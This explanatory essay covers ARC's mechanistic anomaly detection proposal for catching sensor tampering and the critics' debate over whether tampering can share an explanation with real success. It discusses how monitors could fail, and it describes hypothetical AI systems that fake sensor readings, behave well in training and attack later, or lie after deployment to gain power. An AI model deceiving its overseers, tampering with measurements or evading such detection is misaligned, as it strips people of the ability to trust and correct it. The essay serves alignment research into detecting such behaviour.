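# When sensor tampering and real success have the same explanation inside an AI model

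## How could the reason behind a prediction reveal sensor tampering?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed method for noticing when an AI system gets a good-looking result in the wrong way. People first work out why the system's behaviour looks good on cases they trust. They then check whether good-looking behaviour on each new case has the same cause inside the system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of making powerful AI systems helpful and honest, set out the method in 2022. ARC mainly wanted to detect sensor tampering, which means making measurements look good without achieving the outcome people wanted to measure.

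Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a mild form of this problem that occurred in an OpenAI experiment. Researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera, where it only appeared to be holding the ball. Anyone judging by the camera would have rewarded this as if it were a real grasp.

### The diamond in the vault

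ARC studies the problem through a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A building called the SmartVault is full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever robber, so an AI operates them.

The system's two main parts are a predictor and a planner. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The planner searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good. People decide what counts as good by grading forecast videos, and developers train another model to imitate their grades so that the search can run without human graders.

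Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the forecast video. One plan traps the robber. Another lets the robber take the diamond and either leaves a fake on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture. All of these plans get the same grade because their videos appear to show the diamond in place. The planner ranks plans by their forecasts, so if faking the picture is easier than stopping the robber, the search may well return a plan that fakes the picture, even if the planner has no intent to deceive anyone.

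The natural remedy is to add more sensors. Neyman gives the example of a second camera, which views the ball from an angle that the robot arm cannot block at the same time as the first. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks such precautions are sensible but does not want to rely on them, partly because people would have to keep adding sensors while the planner searches for ways around them. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes how repeated hardening could produce systems that work well for a long time, because each round of repairs rules out the easier tricks, and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

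Cleverer versions of the remedy have the same weakness. People could hide some sensors from the AI, but a capable system might find them or infer their positions from what people have done before. People could also run experiments afterwards to check the room, but the AI might be able to fake the results. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes an extreme case in which the AI has covertly built many tiny machines that replace the objects in the room and imitate the result of almost any test. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines produce the cracking sound and the yolk. Searching for a short sequence of actions that would expose the tampering may also fail, because more extensive tampering may take longer to undo. The most thoroughly falsified room could then look the safest. ARC claims only that such failures are possible and does not estimate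 how likely they are.

The predictor may hold the missing information. If a robber rewires a camera, the predictor must somehow take the rewiring into account to forecast correctly what the camera will show. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it has about the world, including facts that the sensors do not show.

Just training the model to answer questions may not solve ELK. Developers can reward correct answers only where people are sure what happened, and two different answering routines would do equally well there. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers match on all the training data but differ when tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when developers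 most need a correct answer.

### What ARC means by an explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid this difficulty by examining how the model produces a prediction. The method therefore depends on what counts as an explanation of a prediction, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* distinguishes two senses of "explanation".

There are two ways to explain why the predictor forecasts an undisturbed diamond. The first is that developers trained the model to match reality, and in reality a diamond that nobody touches stays put. ARC calls this the teleological explanation. The second is based on the model's weights, the fixed numbers that make up a trained model, and its inputs. Together these determine every forecast, so they should be enough to explain it, whatever process produced the weights. ARC calls this the mechanistic explanation, and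 it is the only kind that the method uses.

The explanation has to account for a complicated pattern. A picture of a diamond has millions of pixels, the views from several cameras agree, and the diamond's shape and position hardly change from one moment to the next. Different predictors could produce this pattern in different ways. A simple one might represent objects, including the diamond, as basic items with stable properties. A more elaborate one might simulate light reflecting off atoms, so that the diamond's permanence would be a distant consequence of the physics. For the second kind, ARC is looking for what it calls a heuristic argument that the weights lead to steady images. This is weaker than a proof, which ARC does not expect anyone to find.

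*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduces heuristic arguments by estimating how many twin primes there are below a large number N. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number below N is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so is the number two above it. Calculating exactly how often both are prime is very hard. The default in a heuristic argument is to treat two events as independent unless a connection between them is known, so their probabilities can be multiplied. This gives a probability of 1/(ln N)² for each pair, and about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs in all. For the numbers between 10,000 and 10,100, the same method gives an estimate of about one pair.

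New information can overturn the default. The same argument gives the same estimate for pairs of neighbours, x and x + 1, but that estimate is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighbours that are both prime. For twin primes, the known connections change the estimate much less. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, but other connections lower the estimate. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

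A proof would have to rule out every connection that anyone might have overlooked. Sampling would count the twin primes in some range and extrapolate, without explaining the result. A heuristic argument gives a reason for the result, and it stands until someone finds structure it left out. For the vault, the argument would start from the predictor's weights and usual inputs, trace the quantities the model computes, and end at the prediction of steady pictures of a diamond. ARC did not have a finished formal version of this idea when it proposed the method. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a system for weighing heuristic arguments should have, and knew of no system that had all six.

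### Checking for the normal reason

Given a usable notion of explanation, the proposal takes two steps:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and in which people have good grounds to believe that it *is* safe. Find the explanation for the predictor's good-looking forecasts on this training set. That explanation is the "normal reason".
2. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for some new plan, test whether the normal reason accounts for this forecast too. If it does not, treat the plan as possible tampering.

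In ARC's example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so the footage shows no break. Suppose each frame normally looks like the last because the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. That reason cannot explain why the frames before and after the swap match, because the arrangement changed between them. They match because the robber studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light in the same way. A predictor that correctly forecasts these frames has to account for how the robber made the fake, and a good enough test would detect that.

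The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers whether it would help the robber to leave a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. A diamond ordinarily keeps its structure because the structure is stable under small disturbances. In the heist, the structure survives an enormous disturbance only because somebody engineered the disturbance to leave it unchanged. ARC suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it stays on camera for the normal reason, and that an action which kept it there for the normal reason could reasonably count as not stealing it. The method depends mainly on this claim. The robber example makes it plausible but cannot establish it in general, because it covers only one robber and one imagined predictor.

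An interview by Filan (2023) with Mark Xu, one of the ARC researchers behind the proposal, makes more precise what it means for a reason to stop applying. Imagine an AI that checks every day whether it is earlier than day 50, behaves well if it is, and attacks if it isn't. Its developers train it only up to day 40, and it behaves perfectly throughout. An accurate explanation of that good behaviour has to include the step "this check always comes out true". On day 50 the check comes out false, so that step fails, and the developers can raise the alarm without knowing what the AI was about to do. In this sense, a mechanism is close to an argument for why the behaviour occurs, and an anomaly is a case in which that argument fails.

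This aim differs from that of ordinary anomaly detection, in which a factory might measure its widgets and discard any that fall too far from the average. An input can look strange while the model processes it in the usual way. Xu gives the example of a model that has learned to add and is then given larger numbers than it has seen before. If it adds them by the same procedure, the method should not flag them. Looking for unusual activity inside the model is not enough either. Neyman points out that a simple outlier test on the model's internal values, at least in its naive form, would weight every direction of variation equally, though some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. ARC wants to use the explanation to identify the features that matter and look for anomalies in those.

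The method can also raise false alarms. A check that the year is 2023 or earlier would hold throughout training and fail in 2024 without any tampering. More seriously, if nobody tried to rob the vault in the training set, a brilliant new defence is also an unusual reason for the diamond to look safe, and the method might flag it just as it would a doctored camera.

The plan also needs several things that do not yet exist. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists a formal definition of explanation, a way to find explanations for the behaviours that matter, and a way to check whether a particular instance of a behaviour is due to a particular explanation. It identifies finding explanations as the step where the plan is most likely to fail. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by an ARC researcher, nobody has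 yet turned the hope behind the method for checking particular instances into a precise mathematical conjecture.

### Why a single strange case matters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds its proposals to an unusually strict standard. It says it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see any plausible story about how the algorithm eventually breaks down. Its researchers play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. The builder may argue that the situation makes no sense on closer inspection. If that argument fails, the builder has to revise the method or start again.

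The breaker's situation can be unlikely. In their report on ELK, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, though they expect real models to be much messier. The case still counts because it is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and a sound method should not fail just because the predictor happens to work that way. But the breaker must show a clear failure, in which the diamond is plainly gone and the model has the information that it is gone.

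ARC is this strict because it worries that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and too little time to find a replacement. Working on paper also lets researchers discard weak ideas quickly, without building anything. ARC accepts that the approach may miss methods that would succeed because real models have some helpful structure. A counterexample therefore shows that a method doesn't work for every possible model, but an exotic one may provide little evidence of how often the method would fail on the models that people actually build.

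A counterexample to mechanistic anomaly detection would be a case of tampering in which the predictor makes its forecast for the normal reason. For example, a thief takes the diamond, the cameras still show it, and the predictor forecasts those pictures in the same way it does when the diamond is safe. This is possible because the normal reason is an account of how the predictor computes pictures from its weights and inputs, and nothing guarantees that this account depends on the diamond being in the room. People chose the training set because the diamond was safe in it, but the explanation they find there might depend on something broader that a safe diamond and a skilful theft have in common. The test would then miss the theft. Safety and theft might also work through two different mechanisms inside the predictor, with no efficient procedure for telling which one produced a given forecast.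 In that case, nobody could carry out the test.

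## When do tampering and success have one explanation?

A normal reason would be fairly easy to check if it were a single mechanism, such as light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, but a trained model probably contains many such mechanisms. In its 2022 post on the method, the Alignment Research Center imagines that a thousand heuristics, or rules of thumb, could each explain why pictures stay the same over time. Tampering may be among the mechanisms too. Even if nobody doctored a camera in any training example, tampering may have had a small chance of happening, so the best explanation of the good-looking forecasts would include it. People would then have a long list of mechanisms without knowing which are bad.

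### The detection rule

The appendix to that post proposes a rule that does not require anyone to sort the mechanisms into good and bad. It relies on people preparing the training set carefully enough that tampering is very rare in it. The rule has four steps:

1. Find the full explanation, which ARC writes as π, for the fact that the predictor often forecasts a safe-looking diamond on the training set.
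2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of those forecasts that comes from tampering or other bad mechanisms.
3. Keep every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the training set. A sub-explanation selects some of the mechanisms in π and leaves out the others.
4. For a new plan with a good-looking forecast, work out how much of that forecast each kept sub-explanation accounts for. The lowest figure is the plan's score.

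ARC calls the kept sub-explanations "plausibly good" because any one of them could be the complete set of good mechanisms. A low score means at least one of them leaves out whatever produced the new forecast but accounts for nearly everything in training. ARC would then assume tampering and have the planner choose a different plan.

For example, suppose three mechanisms account for all the good-looking forecasts on the training set. An undisturbed diamond explains 0.70 of them, a foiled theft explains 0.2999, and a replaced camera feed explains 0.0001. If ε is 0.001, a sub-explanation has to account for at least 0.999 of the forecasts.

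| Sub-explanation | Share of training behaviour | Kept? | Covers a foiled theft? | Covers a replaced feed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 1.0000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undisturbed diamond and foiled theft | 0.9999 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Undisturbed diamond and replaced feed | 0.7001 | No | No | Yes |
| Foiled theft and replaced feed | 0.3000 | No | Yes | Yes |

No single mechanism reaches 0.999 either, so the rule keeps only the top two rows. If a new plan replaces the camera feed, the full explanation accounts for the forecast, but the pair that leaves out the feed accounts for none of it. The score is therefore 0, and the rule flags the plan. If the plan foils a theft, both sub-explanations account for the forecast completely, so the score is 1 and the plan passes.

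When exactly one mechanism produces each forecast, as in this example, the rule flags any mechanism whose share of the training behaviour is ε or less and passes the rest. Any ε from 0.0001 to just under 0.2999 would therefore give the same two results. The rule does not depend on whether a mechanism is honest, so foiled thefts pass only because they are common in training.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the same reasoning to a much simpler world. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across it. Two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. The second often fires 100 steps after the first because a glider has passed from one to the other. ARC supposes that gliders account for 99.99 percent of this correlation and that the other 0.01 percent comes from "acorns",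 patterns that grow outward from a point between the sensors and set off both. If the threshold is 99.9 percent, an explanation based on gliders alone is adequate. It doesn't cover acorns, so the rule flags every one. ARC had first hoped that the simplest adequate explanation would leave out such oddities. It still thinks simplicity helps, but not in every case, so the rule flags an input if *any* adequate explanation fails to cover it.

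The rule can also raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a behaviour with a billion equally important causes, perhaps a billion types of object permanence, and an ε of one in a billion. Each type is then rare enough to leave out. Taken literally, the rule would flag every ordinary forecast, because each depends on a type that some kept sub-explanation omits. ARC considers such errors manageable. Developers could make ε smaller, if the training set is clean enough, or have the AI propose plans that succeed for roughly the same mix of reasons as in training.

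### Tampering through the main mechanism

In the worked example, "undisturbed diamond" is a human label. A real explanation would be a long series of deductions about the model, and ARC points out that its parts would not come labelled as "gliders" and "acorns". A mechanism that people take to be about an undisturbed diamond might depend on something a little broader.

Suppose the mechanism behind 70% of the training cases produces a steady picture whenever some condition holds, and in the training set that condition held only when nobody had touched the diamond. The planner searches through many plans and finds one that meets the condition even though a thief has taken the diamond. Both kept sub-explanations include this mechanism, so both fully account for the forecast. The score is 1 and the plan passes, as it would if the diamond were safe.

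A larger ε would not help. A sub-explanation could leave out this mechanism only if ε let it miss 0.70 of the training behaviour. With ε that large, the rule would also flag every quiet night on which the diamond really was untouched.

The general case needs a little notation. Let share(S) be the share of the training behaviour that a sub-explanation S accounts for, and let cover(S, x) be the fraction of the good-looking forecast on a new plan x that S accounts for. The rule keeps every S for which

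share(S) ≥ (1 − ε) × share(π),

and the score of x is the smallest value of cover(S, x) among the sub-explanations it keeps. A plan x is a shared-explanation case if it meets four conditions:

- The predictor correctly forecasts that the sensors will look good.
- They look good because of tampering, and the diamond is not safe.
- Tampering makes up less than ε of the good-looking cases in the training set.
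- cover(S, x) = 1 for *every* kept sub-explanation S.

The word "every" is needed because one explanation that covers both the theft and the honest cases always exists. The full explanation π covers the replaced feed along with everything else, and the rule always keeps it. A counterexample has to leave the rule with no adequate explanation that omits the tampering. The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes. If the predictor forecast a diamond and the camera then showed an empty pedestal, people would see the error and could train on it.

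These conditions are only as exact as the two quantities in them. In the worked example the mechanisms never overlap, so their shares add up, but ARC does not expect real explanations to separate so cleanly. Developers would need a way to measure how much of a single forecast an argument captures. ARC is tentatively optimistic that this is possible, at least for cumulant propagation, a scheme that carries averages, variances and more detailed statistics through a computation step by step. Progress may be slow, though, because according to the more recent overview by one of its researchers, ARC has put mechanistic anomaly detection "mostly on the back burner" while it studies why models perform well.

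### Contaminated data and indistinguishable mechanisms

The rule can also pass tampering when the theft and the honest cases have different explanations, for example because the training set is contaminated. Suppose the people who assembled the set missed some doctored footage, so the replaced feed accounts for 0.002 of the good-looking forecasts, foiled thefts for 0.298, and the undisturbed diamond still for 0.70. Without the feed, the other two mechanisms account for 0.998, which is below the required 0.999. The rule therefore keeps only the full explanation, which includes the feed. A new plan that replaces the feed scores 1, so the rule has to accept it.

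This is not a shared-explanation case, because tampering makes up more than ε of the training set. Unlike a shared explanation, it can be fixed by raising ε. If developers raise ε to 0.003, the pair without the feed qualifies again, so the rule flags the feed and still passes the foiled theft. This works as long as tampering is rarer in training than every honest mechanism that developers want to keep. If some honest defence made up only 0.0015 of the training set, any ε large enough to catch the feed would flag that defence too.

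Developers therefore need a good idea of how much tampering the training set contains. In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu argues that if a model never misbehaves in a million samples, it can hardly be misbehaving much more often than once in a million, or somebody would have seen it. He says he is assuming a clean training set. His argument applies only to misbehaviour that people would notice. The people who check the data would miss any tampering that fools them, however many samples they collected.

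*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, says it is probably impossible to build a training set that is diverse enough and also free of misbehaviour by the AI. These requirements conflict because, for the rule to pass foiled thefts, the training set has to include thefts and a system capable of foiling them, and such a system may also have opportunities to tamper.

Tampering and success sharing an explanation is a different problem from their having different mechanisms that people can't tell apart. The Alignment Research Center says it hopes to show that sensor tampering always uses a different mechanism from real success, and that people can tell different mechanisms apart. A shared explanation would refute the first claim. Indistinguishable mechanisms would refute the second, even if tampering always had its own mechanism.

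In the original example, the replaced feed has its own mechanism with a share of 0.0001, and the correct score for a plan that uses it is 0. But if no efficient procedure can tell whether the feed or an undisturbed diamond produced a given forecast, nobody can work out the score. ARC's closest example of this so far comes from Carmichael numbers, which pass a simple test for prime numbers without being prime. Developers would need a discriminator, which tells the two mechanisms apart, but it would not help if tampering and success shared an explanation, because there would be only one mechanism to find.

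### The replica diamond

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that tampering always uses a different mechanism from real success. A theft that leaves an atom-for-atom replica of the stone is a good test, because no camera or other instrument could find a difference after the swap. ARC still claims that the explanation is different, because it has to account for what happens between two frames as well as for each picture.

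The original's atoms stay in place because small jolts cannot move them, while the replica has the same arrangement only because somebody built it that way. Under the detection rule, a sub-explanation that omits the fact that people sometimes build replicas can still account for almost all of the training set. But it accounts for none of the continuity in the heist, so the score is 0.

The argument also holds for a cruder predictor that doesn't simulate atoms. Such a predictor might just keep a record of which objects are where and draw each picture from that record. To forecast the heist correctly, it would still have to infer that the robber swaps one stone for another, which it doesn't need to do on a night without a robbery.

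However, the result depends on how far back the explanation goes. If it began just after the swap, with a certain arrangement of atoms already on the pedestal, everything from there to the camera would be the same for the original and the replica. The replica has a different explanation only because ARC's explanation also includes how the atoms got there.

Including this history can make the rule too strict, which ARC illustrates with strawberries. It asks what would count as a strawberry if the normal reason had to explain 99.9999 percent of the correlation between a strawberry's shape, colour, seeds, flavour and so on. A convincing laboratory imitation would fail, as people would want. An atomic replica would also fail, because its properties occur together as a result of copying. So would a berry from a plant grown with a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome, even though it developed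 through the same biological processes as any other strawberry. The same problem arises with gliders. If the glider that set off the sensors came from a "glider gun", a structure that emits one glider after another, the rule would probably classify it as an anomaly, because the explanation from training also covers how gliders form.

The post's author first thought that rejecting the atomic replica was a bug, but later decided it was "exactly the right behavior". If he asked an AI to move him somewhere, he would not want it to kill him and put a perfect copy at the destination. This reasoning is persuasive for people, whose histories matter to them, but less so for a diamond whose owner only means to sell it, and rejecting the strawberry from the copied genome seems excessive. For a safety test, these errors are at least on the cautious side. ARC's proposed two-sensor test is meant to reduce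 them by making the explanation depend less on what happened earlier.

The replica case therefore supports ARC on the fairly narrow point that a perfect copy of the diamond does not make the forecast arise for the normal reason, so long as the explanation includes the stone's history. A shared explanation would require a predictor whose ordinary way of forecasting a steady picture is broad enough to cover the theft, including that history, and the replica case does not rule out such a predictor.

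### Can a definition settle the matter?

In its other reply, the Alignment Research Center suggests that the diamond could count as not stolen if it stays on camera for the normal reason. On this view, no theft could have the same explanation as success, because anything with the normal explanation would not count as theft.

The definition is harmless for a predictor that follows the atoms. If the picture is steady because the original atoms never left the pedestal, then nobody has stolen the diamond in any sense that the owner cares about. But the definition can fail when the main mechanism is broader than people think. A plan can then score 1 and count as no theft under the definition, even though the owner opens the vault and finds the pedestal empty. The definition gives the right answer only if the normal reason for the steady picture depends on the diamond being there, which is the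 point in dispute.

ARC adds that it ultimately cares about realistic situations in which people appear to be safe, not about the wording. A definition would be even less reassuring in those situations. If cameras show healthy people who are in fact dead, the harm is the same even if the forecast came from the usual mechanism.

In its later post on telling mechanisms apart, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) warns against a similar argument, that an AI which cannot tell tampering from success does not "know" it is tampering, so its behaviour is not an alignment failure. ARC objects that "knowledge" remains so vague that people could use it to explain away any failure they do not understand, while the AI would still have disempowered humanity. The same caution applies to "normal reason", which has no formal definition yet either. Critics have also argued that replies of this kind make the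 approach unfalsifiable. The four conditions above avoid this problem by treating the diamond's safety separately from the explanation of the forecast, so one can fail without the other.

### How finely can an explanation be divided?

The rule assumes that π comes in sensible pieces, and it breaks down if a sub-explanation can cover an arbitrary selection of individual cases. The Alignment Research Center says that choosing a sub-explanation should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label any case good or bad arbitrarily.

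ARC shows in the glider post what would go wrong. Take any event X that is true of the new input but rare in training, such as a particular pattern of dust on the camera lens. Then divide the main mechanism into two pieces:

- The diamond is undisturbed, and the lens has this pattern of dust.
- The diamond is undisturbed, and the lens does not have this pattern.

Suppose the piece with the dust accounts for 0.00001 of the training behaviour. A sub-explanation can leave it out and still account for 0.99999, well above the required 0.999. But that sub-explanation accounts for none of the forecast for the new input, so the input scores 0 even though the diamond is safe. Every input has some rare feature like this, so the rule would flag every input.

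ARC hopes to block this using the structure of explanations, and suggests two ways. The first relies on the fact that the argument from an undisturbed diamond to a steady picture works with or without the dust, so a sub-explanation that mentions the dust needlessly could still count as covering inputs where the lens looks different. The second is to find a single explanation π first and then consider only its parts. If π never mentions dust, then "the diamond is undisturbed and the lens has no dust" is hopefully not one of them. Neither approach is established, because ARC has no finished account of what the parts of an explanation are.

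Pieces that are too large cause the opposite problem. If π were a single piece, the only explanation to keep would be π itself, and the rule would pass every theft. Whether a theft is a shared-explanation case therefore depends partly on how we divide π into pieces.

Whether tampering and success have different explanations matters a great deal for models that deceive on purpose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a model that predicts videos but wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately during training in order to survive, then gives false answers after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but ARC hopes that their explanations differ. In training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the videos, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. A sub-explanation that treats honesty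 as fixed can therefore account for the training set but not for the lies.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, doubts that this will work. A schemer, meaning a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later, may always choose whichever action best helps it gain power in the long term. If it betrays people after cooperating throughout training, its reason is in one sense the same as before. If it had already committed small, invisible acts of sabotage during training, betrayal would not be entirely new, and the training set would be contaminated.

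The "day 50" example from Xu's interview suggests an answer. Any explanation of why the schemer behaved well throughout training has to include the fact that good behaviour always came out as the better choice, and that stops being true on the day of the betrayal. This answer is strong if the behaviour to be explained is honest conduct, but weaker if it is only that results look good on the sensors. A schemer that tampers with the sensors also makes the results look good, so "the model makes results look good because this serves its aims" is true both before and after the betrayal. To catch the tampering, π would have to divide that piece further, according to how the model makes the results look good.

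Nobody knows how far the division should go. The former researcher suspects the method would raise a false alarm whenever a robber used a somewhat unfamiliar drilling machine, while others at ARC expect false alarms only from more outlandish events. But he is not sure this is a real disagreement yet, because ARC has nothing close to a working algorithm that could settle it.

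## Have critics found a case that defeats the method?

Critics have suggested several ways in which sensor tampering could have the same explanation as real success, but none has described a case in enough detail to show that the method would miss it. Most of the suggestions come from Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma, who commented on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post about the method. Paul Christiano, who wrote the post, answered both, saying he was very interested in counterexamples but did not think these worked. Neither side could prove its case because "explanation" had no formal definition, so much of the exchange is about what a convincing counterexample would have to contain.

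### A different concept of a lasting diamond

Kumar's main objection is that the model's concepts may not match people's. People would explain the steady pictures by saying that there was a diamond in the vault, that the cameras worked, and that the predictor understands such things roughly as people do. ARC's explanation traces how groups of circuits turn inputs into pictures. Part of it may look like object permanence, the idea that things go on existing when nobody disturbs them, but even if that resemblance holds throughout the training set, it may not hold elsewhere.

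Kumar describes two ways this could go wrong. The circuits might never have represented object permanence, and might only have produced similar results on the training inputs. Or the predictor might have a diamond-like concept that leads to the same pictures but that people would reject if they understood it. Varma adds a superhumanly intelligent robber who exploits the difference between that concept and the human one.

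For instance, suppose the predictor counts the diamond as present whenever an object that looks and weighs the same is on the pedestal. In training, the only such object is the diamond, so nobody notices that the predictor's concept is too broad. If a robber swaps the diamond for a good fake, the predictor still counts the diamond as present, even though the owner's diamond is gone.

Christiano accepts most of this. He does not expect trained models to be simulations of the world, or their explanations to use human concepts, and he is happy to assume that the model is as strange as possible. But he does not accept the human account as a rival explanation. A heuristic argument has to show how correlations between the activations, the values the model computes internally, lead to human-like predictions, rather than just take it as given that the predictor works.

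His main reply is that the detection rule flags a forecast if any one adequate sub-explanation fails to cover it, so a mismatch alone does not defeat the method. Kumar may well be right that some explanation covers both the honest cases and the theft, but the rule still flags the theft if another adequate explanation covers only the honest cases.

Like the cruder predictor in the replica case, the predictor with the broad concept has to work out the swap before it can forecast the heist, and it skips that step on a quiet night. On both nights it then records a diamond-like object on the pedestal and draws the picture in the same way. But an explanation can leave out the step of working out the swap and still account for almost all of the training set. That explanation does not cover the theft, so the rule flags the theft, even though the predictor's concept never distinguished the fake from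 the real stone.

A critic could try to design a predictor without the extra step, one that has no concept of objects and works only with the pattern of light reaching each camera. It carries the pattern forward from one frame to the next unless a check finds something that would change it. The check finds nothing either on a quiet night or when the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between frames, so both forecasts seem to follow the same rule. But a full explanation also has to cover why the check found nothing. On the quiet night, nothing in the plan affects the pedestal. In the heist, removing the diamond would change the light, but the fake cancels that change. The assumption that nothing happens on the pedestal is therefore enough to explain the result for nearly all of the training set, but not for the heist.

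The two forecasts would have the same explanation if the predictor ignored the pedestal altogether. But then it would also forecast a steady picture when a clumsy robber takes the diamond and leaves nothing behind. Developers could see this ordinary mistake and correct it with more training. A predictor that is right about both clumsy and skilful thefts needs a way to tell them apart, and this gives the rule something to leave out.

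An exception arises if every robber leaves a perfect fake, because a predictor that ignores the pedestal then never makes a visible mistake. Its forecast for each heist is correct even though the diamond is gone, and the forecast has the same explanation as on a quiet night. This meets the four conditions for a shared-explanation case. But ARC counts a failure only if the model has the information that the diamond is gone. This predictor never computed that information, so no method of reading the model could recover it.

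### What a valid counterexample needs

Christiano's replies to Kumar under the Alignment Research Center's post amount to a specification. To defeat the method, a critic would have to supply:

- **An event.** Something happens in the world that makes the diamond look undisturbed when it is not. It may be a familiar trick, such as a fake stone or a doctored camera, or something completely beyond human understanding.
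- **A correct forecast.** The sensors really do show a diamond, as the predictor said they would.
- **A circuit.** Some computation inside the predictor produces both the ordinary forecasts and this one.
- **An explanation that always covers both.** It accounts for steady pictures in training and for the new forecast, and no adequate sub-explanation leaves the new forecast out.

The critic is otherwise free to use an incredibly strange model, and Christiano told Varma that the example could use fictional physics. He also welcomed small steps towards an example. He tentatively thought that no such case exists, and found it very plausible that nobody can give a concrete example because the algorithm works.

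These demands are reasonable, because a story about an "alien concept" can sound alarming without including anything the rule would miss. The attempts above fail because the shared concept or circuit comes late in the computation, and the honest and dishonest cases reach it through different earlier steps.

But the last demand is very hard to meet at present. To show that no adequate sub-explanation leaves out the theft, a critic would have to know all the sub-explanations, and ARC cannot list them either. Christiano admits that nobody can settle the question confidently without a satisfactory notion of heuristic argument. The lack of a finished counterexample is therefore only weak evidence for the method. In ARC's own game between a builder and a breaker, the breaker usually needs only a plausible story about how an algorithm fails. Kumar arguably supplied one, and Christiano responded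 with questions, as the builder usually does.

### Could anything count against the method?

Kumar also made a more basic objection, which he described as a bold claim he was not very confident in. He called the approach unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible case could show it to be wrong. As he sees it, a counterexample would need three features:

1. The sensors show a diamond that looks safe, just as the predictor forecast.
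2. The predictor "knows" that somebody has stolen the diamond or put it in danger.
3. The forecast has the same explanation as the good-looking forecasts in training.

He argues that the second and third features conflict, because a predictor that knows about the theft does not make its forecast for the usual reason. ARC would then seem to have defined "the predictor knows P" as "there is a mechanistic explanation that starts from P", and to have declared the problem solved because people can search for and compare explanations.

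The predictor that ignores the pedestal shows why this matters. It has the first and third features, and the diamond is gone, but it is not a counterexample because it lacks the second feature. If a defender of the method could say of every missed theft that the model did not really know about it, no missed theft could ever count against the method.

In his reply, Christiano first lists ways in which the Alignment Research Center's plan could fail:

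- There may be no notion of explanation with the properties ARC needs.
- Developers may be unable to tell whether an explanation applies to a particular input.
- There may be so many sub-explanations that the method constantly raises false alarms.
- Nobody may find an efficient way to produce explanations for the behaviours that matter.

This list is accurate, but it doesn't answer Kumar, because a plan can be very hard to carry out and still depend on a claim that nothing could refute.

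Christiano thinks Kumar is attacking the claim that a model does not know anything unusual is happening if every small heuristic argument that explains the training behaviour also applies to the current input. He suggests three ways to test this claim. The first is to look for cases where people would intuitively say the model knows the difference between two mechanisms, although no heuristic argument separates them. The second is to look for any plausible case in which ordinary training produces a model that pursues "a coherent and complex plan to tamper with the sensors" and no heuristic argument distinguishes this from the normal reason for the sensor readings. The third, if ARC solves the formal problems, is to run the method on real models with known tampering or with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

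The second test is the best answer to Kumar because it does not mention knowledge, which Christiano calls "just an intuitive waypoint" that people can skip if it causes confusion. Kumar's conflict then disappears, because a complex plan to tamper and the absence of any distinguishing argument do not contradict each other by definition. The test also explains why the predictor that ignores the pedestal is a poor counterexample. Its forecasts are right because robbers happen to be skilful, and no part of it computes how to fool the cameras.

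The first test is weaker because it relies on people's intuitions about what a model knows, and a defender could always reply that those intuitions are mistaken. The third test would provide real evidence, though Christiano concedes that good results on such models would not imply success against real sensor tampering. He still expects this evidence to be stronger than the evidence for most approaches to alignment, because he sees no particular reason for the method to break down when models reach about human ability.

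He also concedes that all three tests are difficult for now, without a clear formal account of heuristic arguments. He compares this to a three-step plan whose third step is hard to judge before knowing how the first turned out. So Kumar was wrong to say that nothing could ever refute the method, but right that no one could yet test it decisively. The first step is still unfinished. In its more recent research overview, the Alignment Research Center says that it uses the word "mechanistic" without a clear definition.

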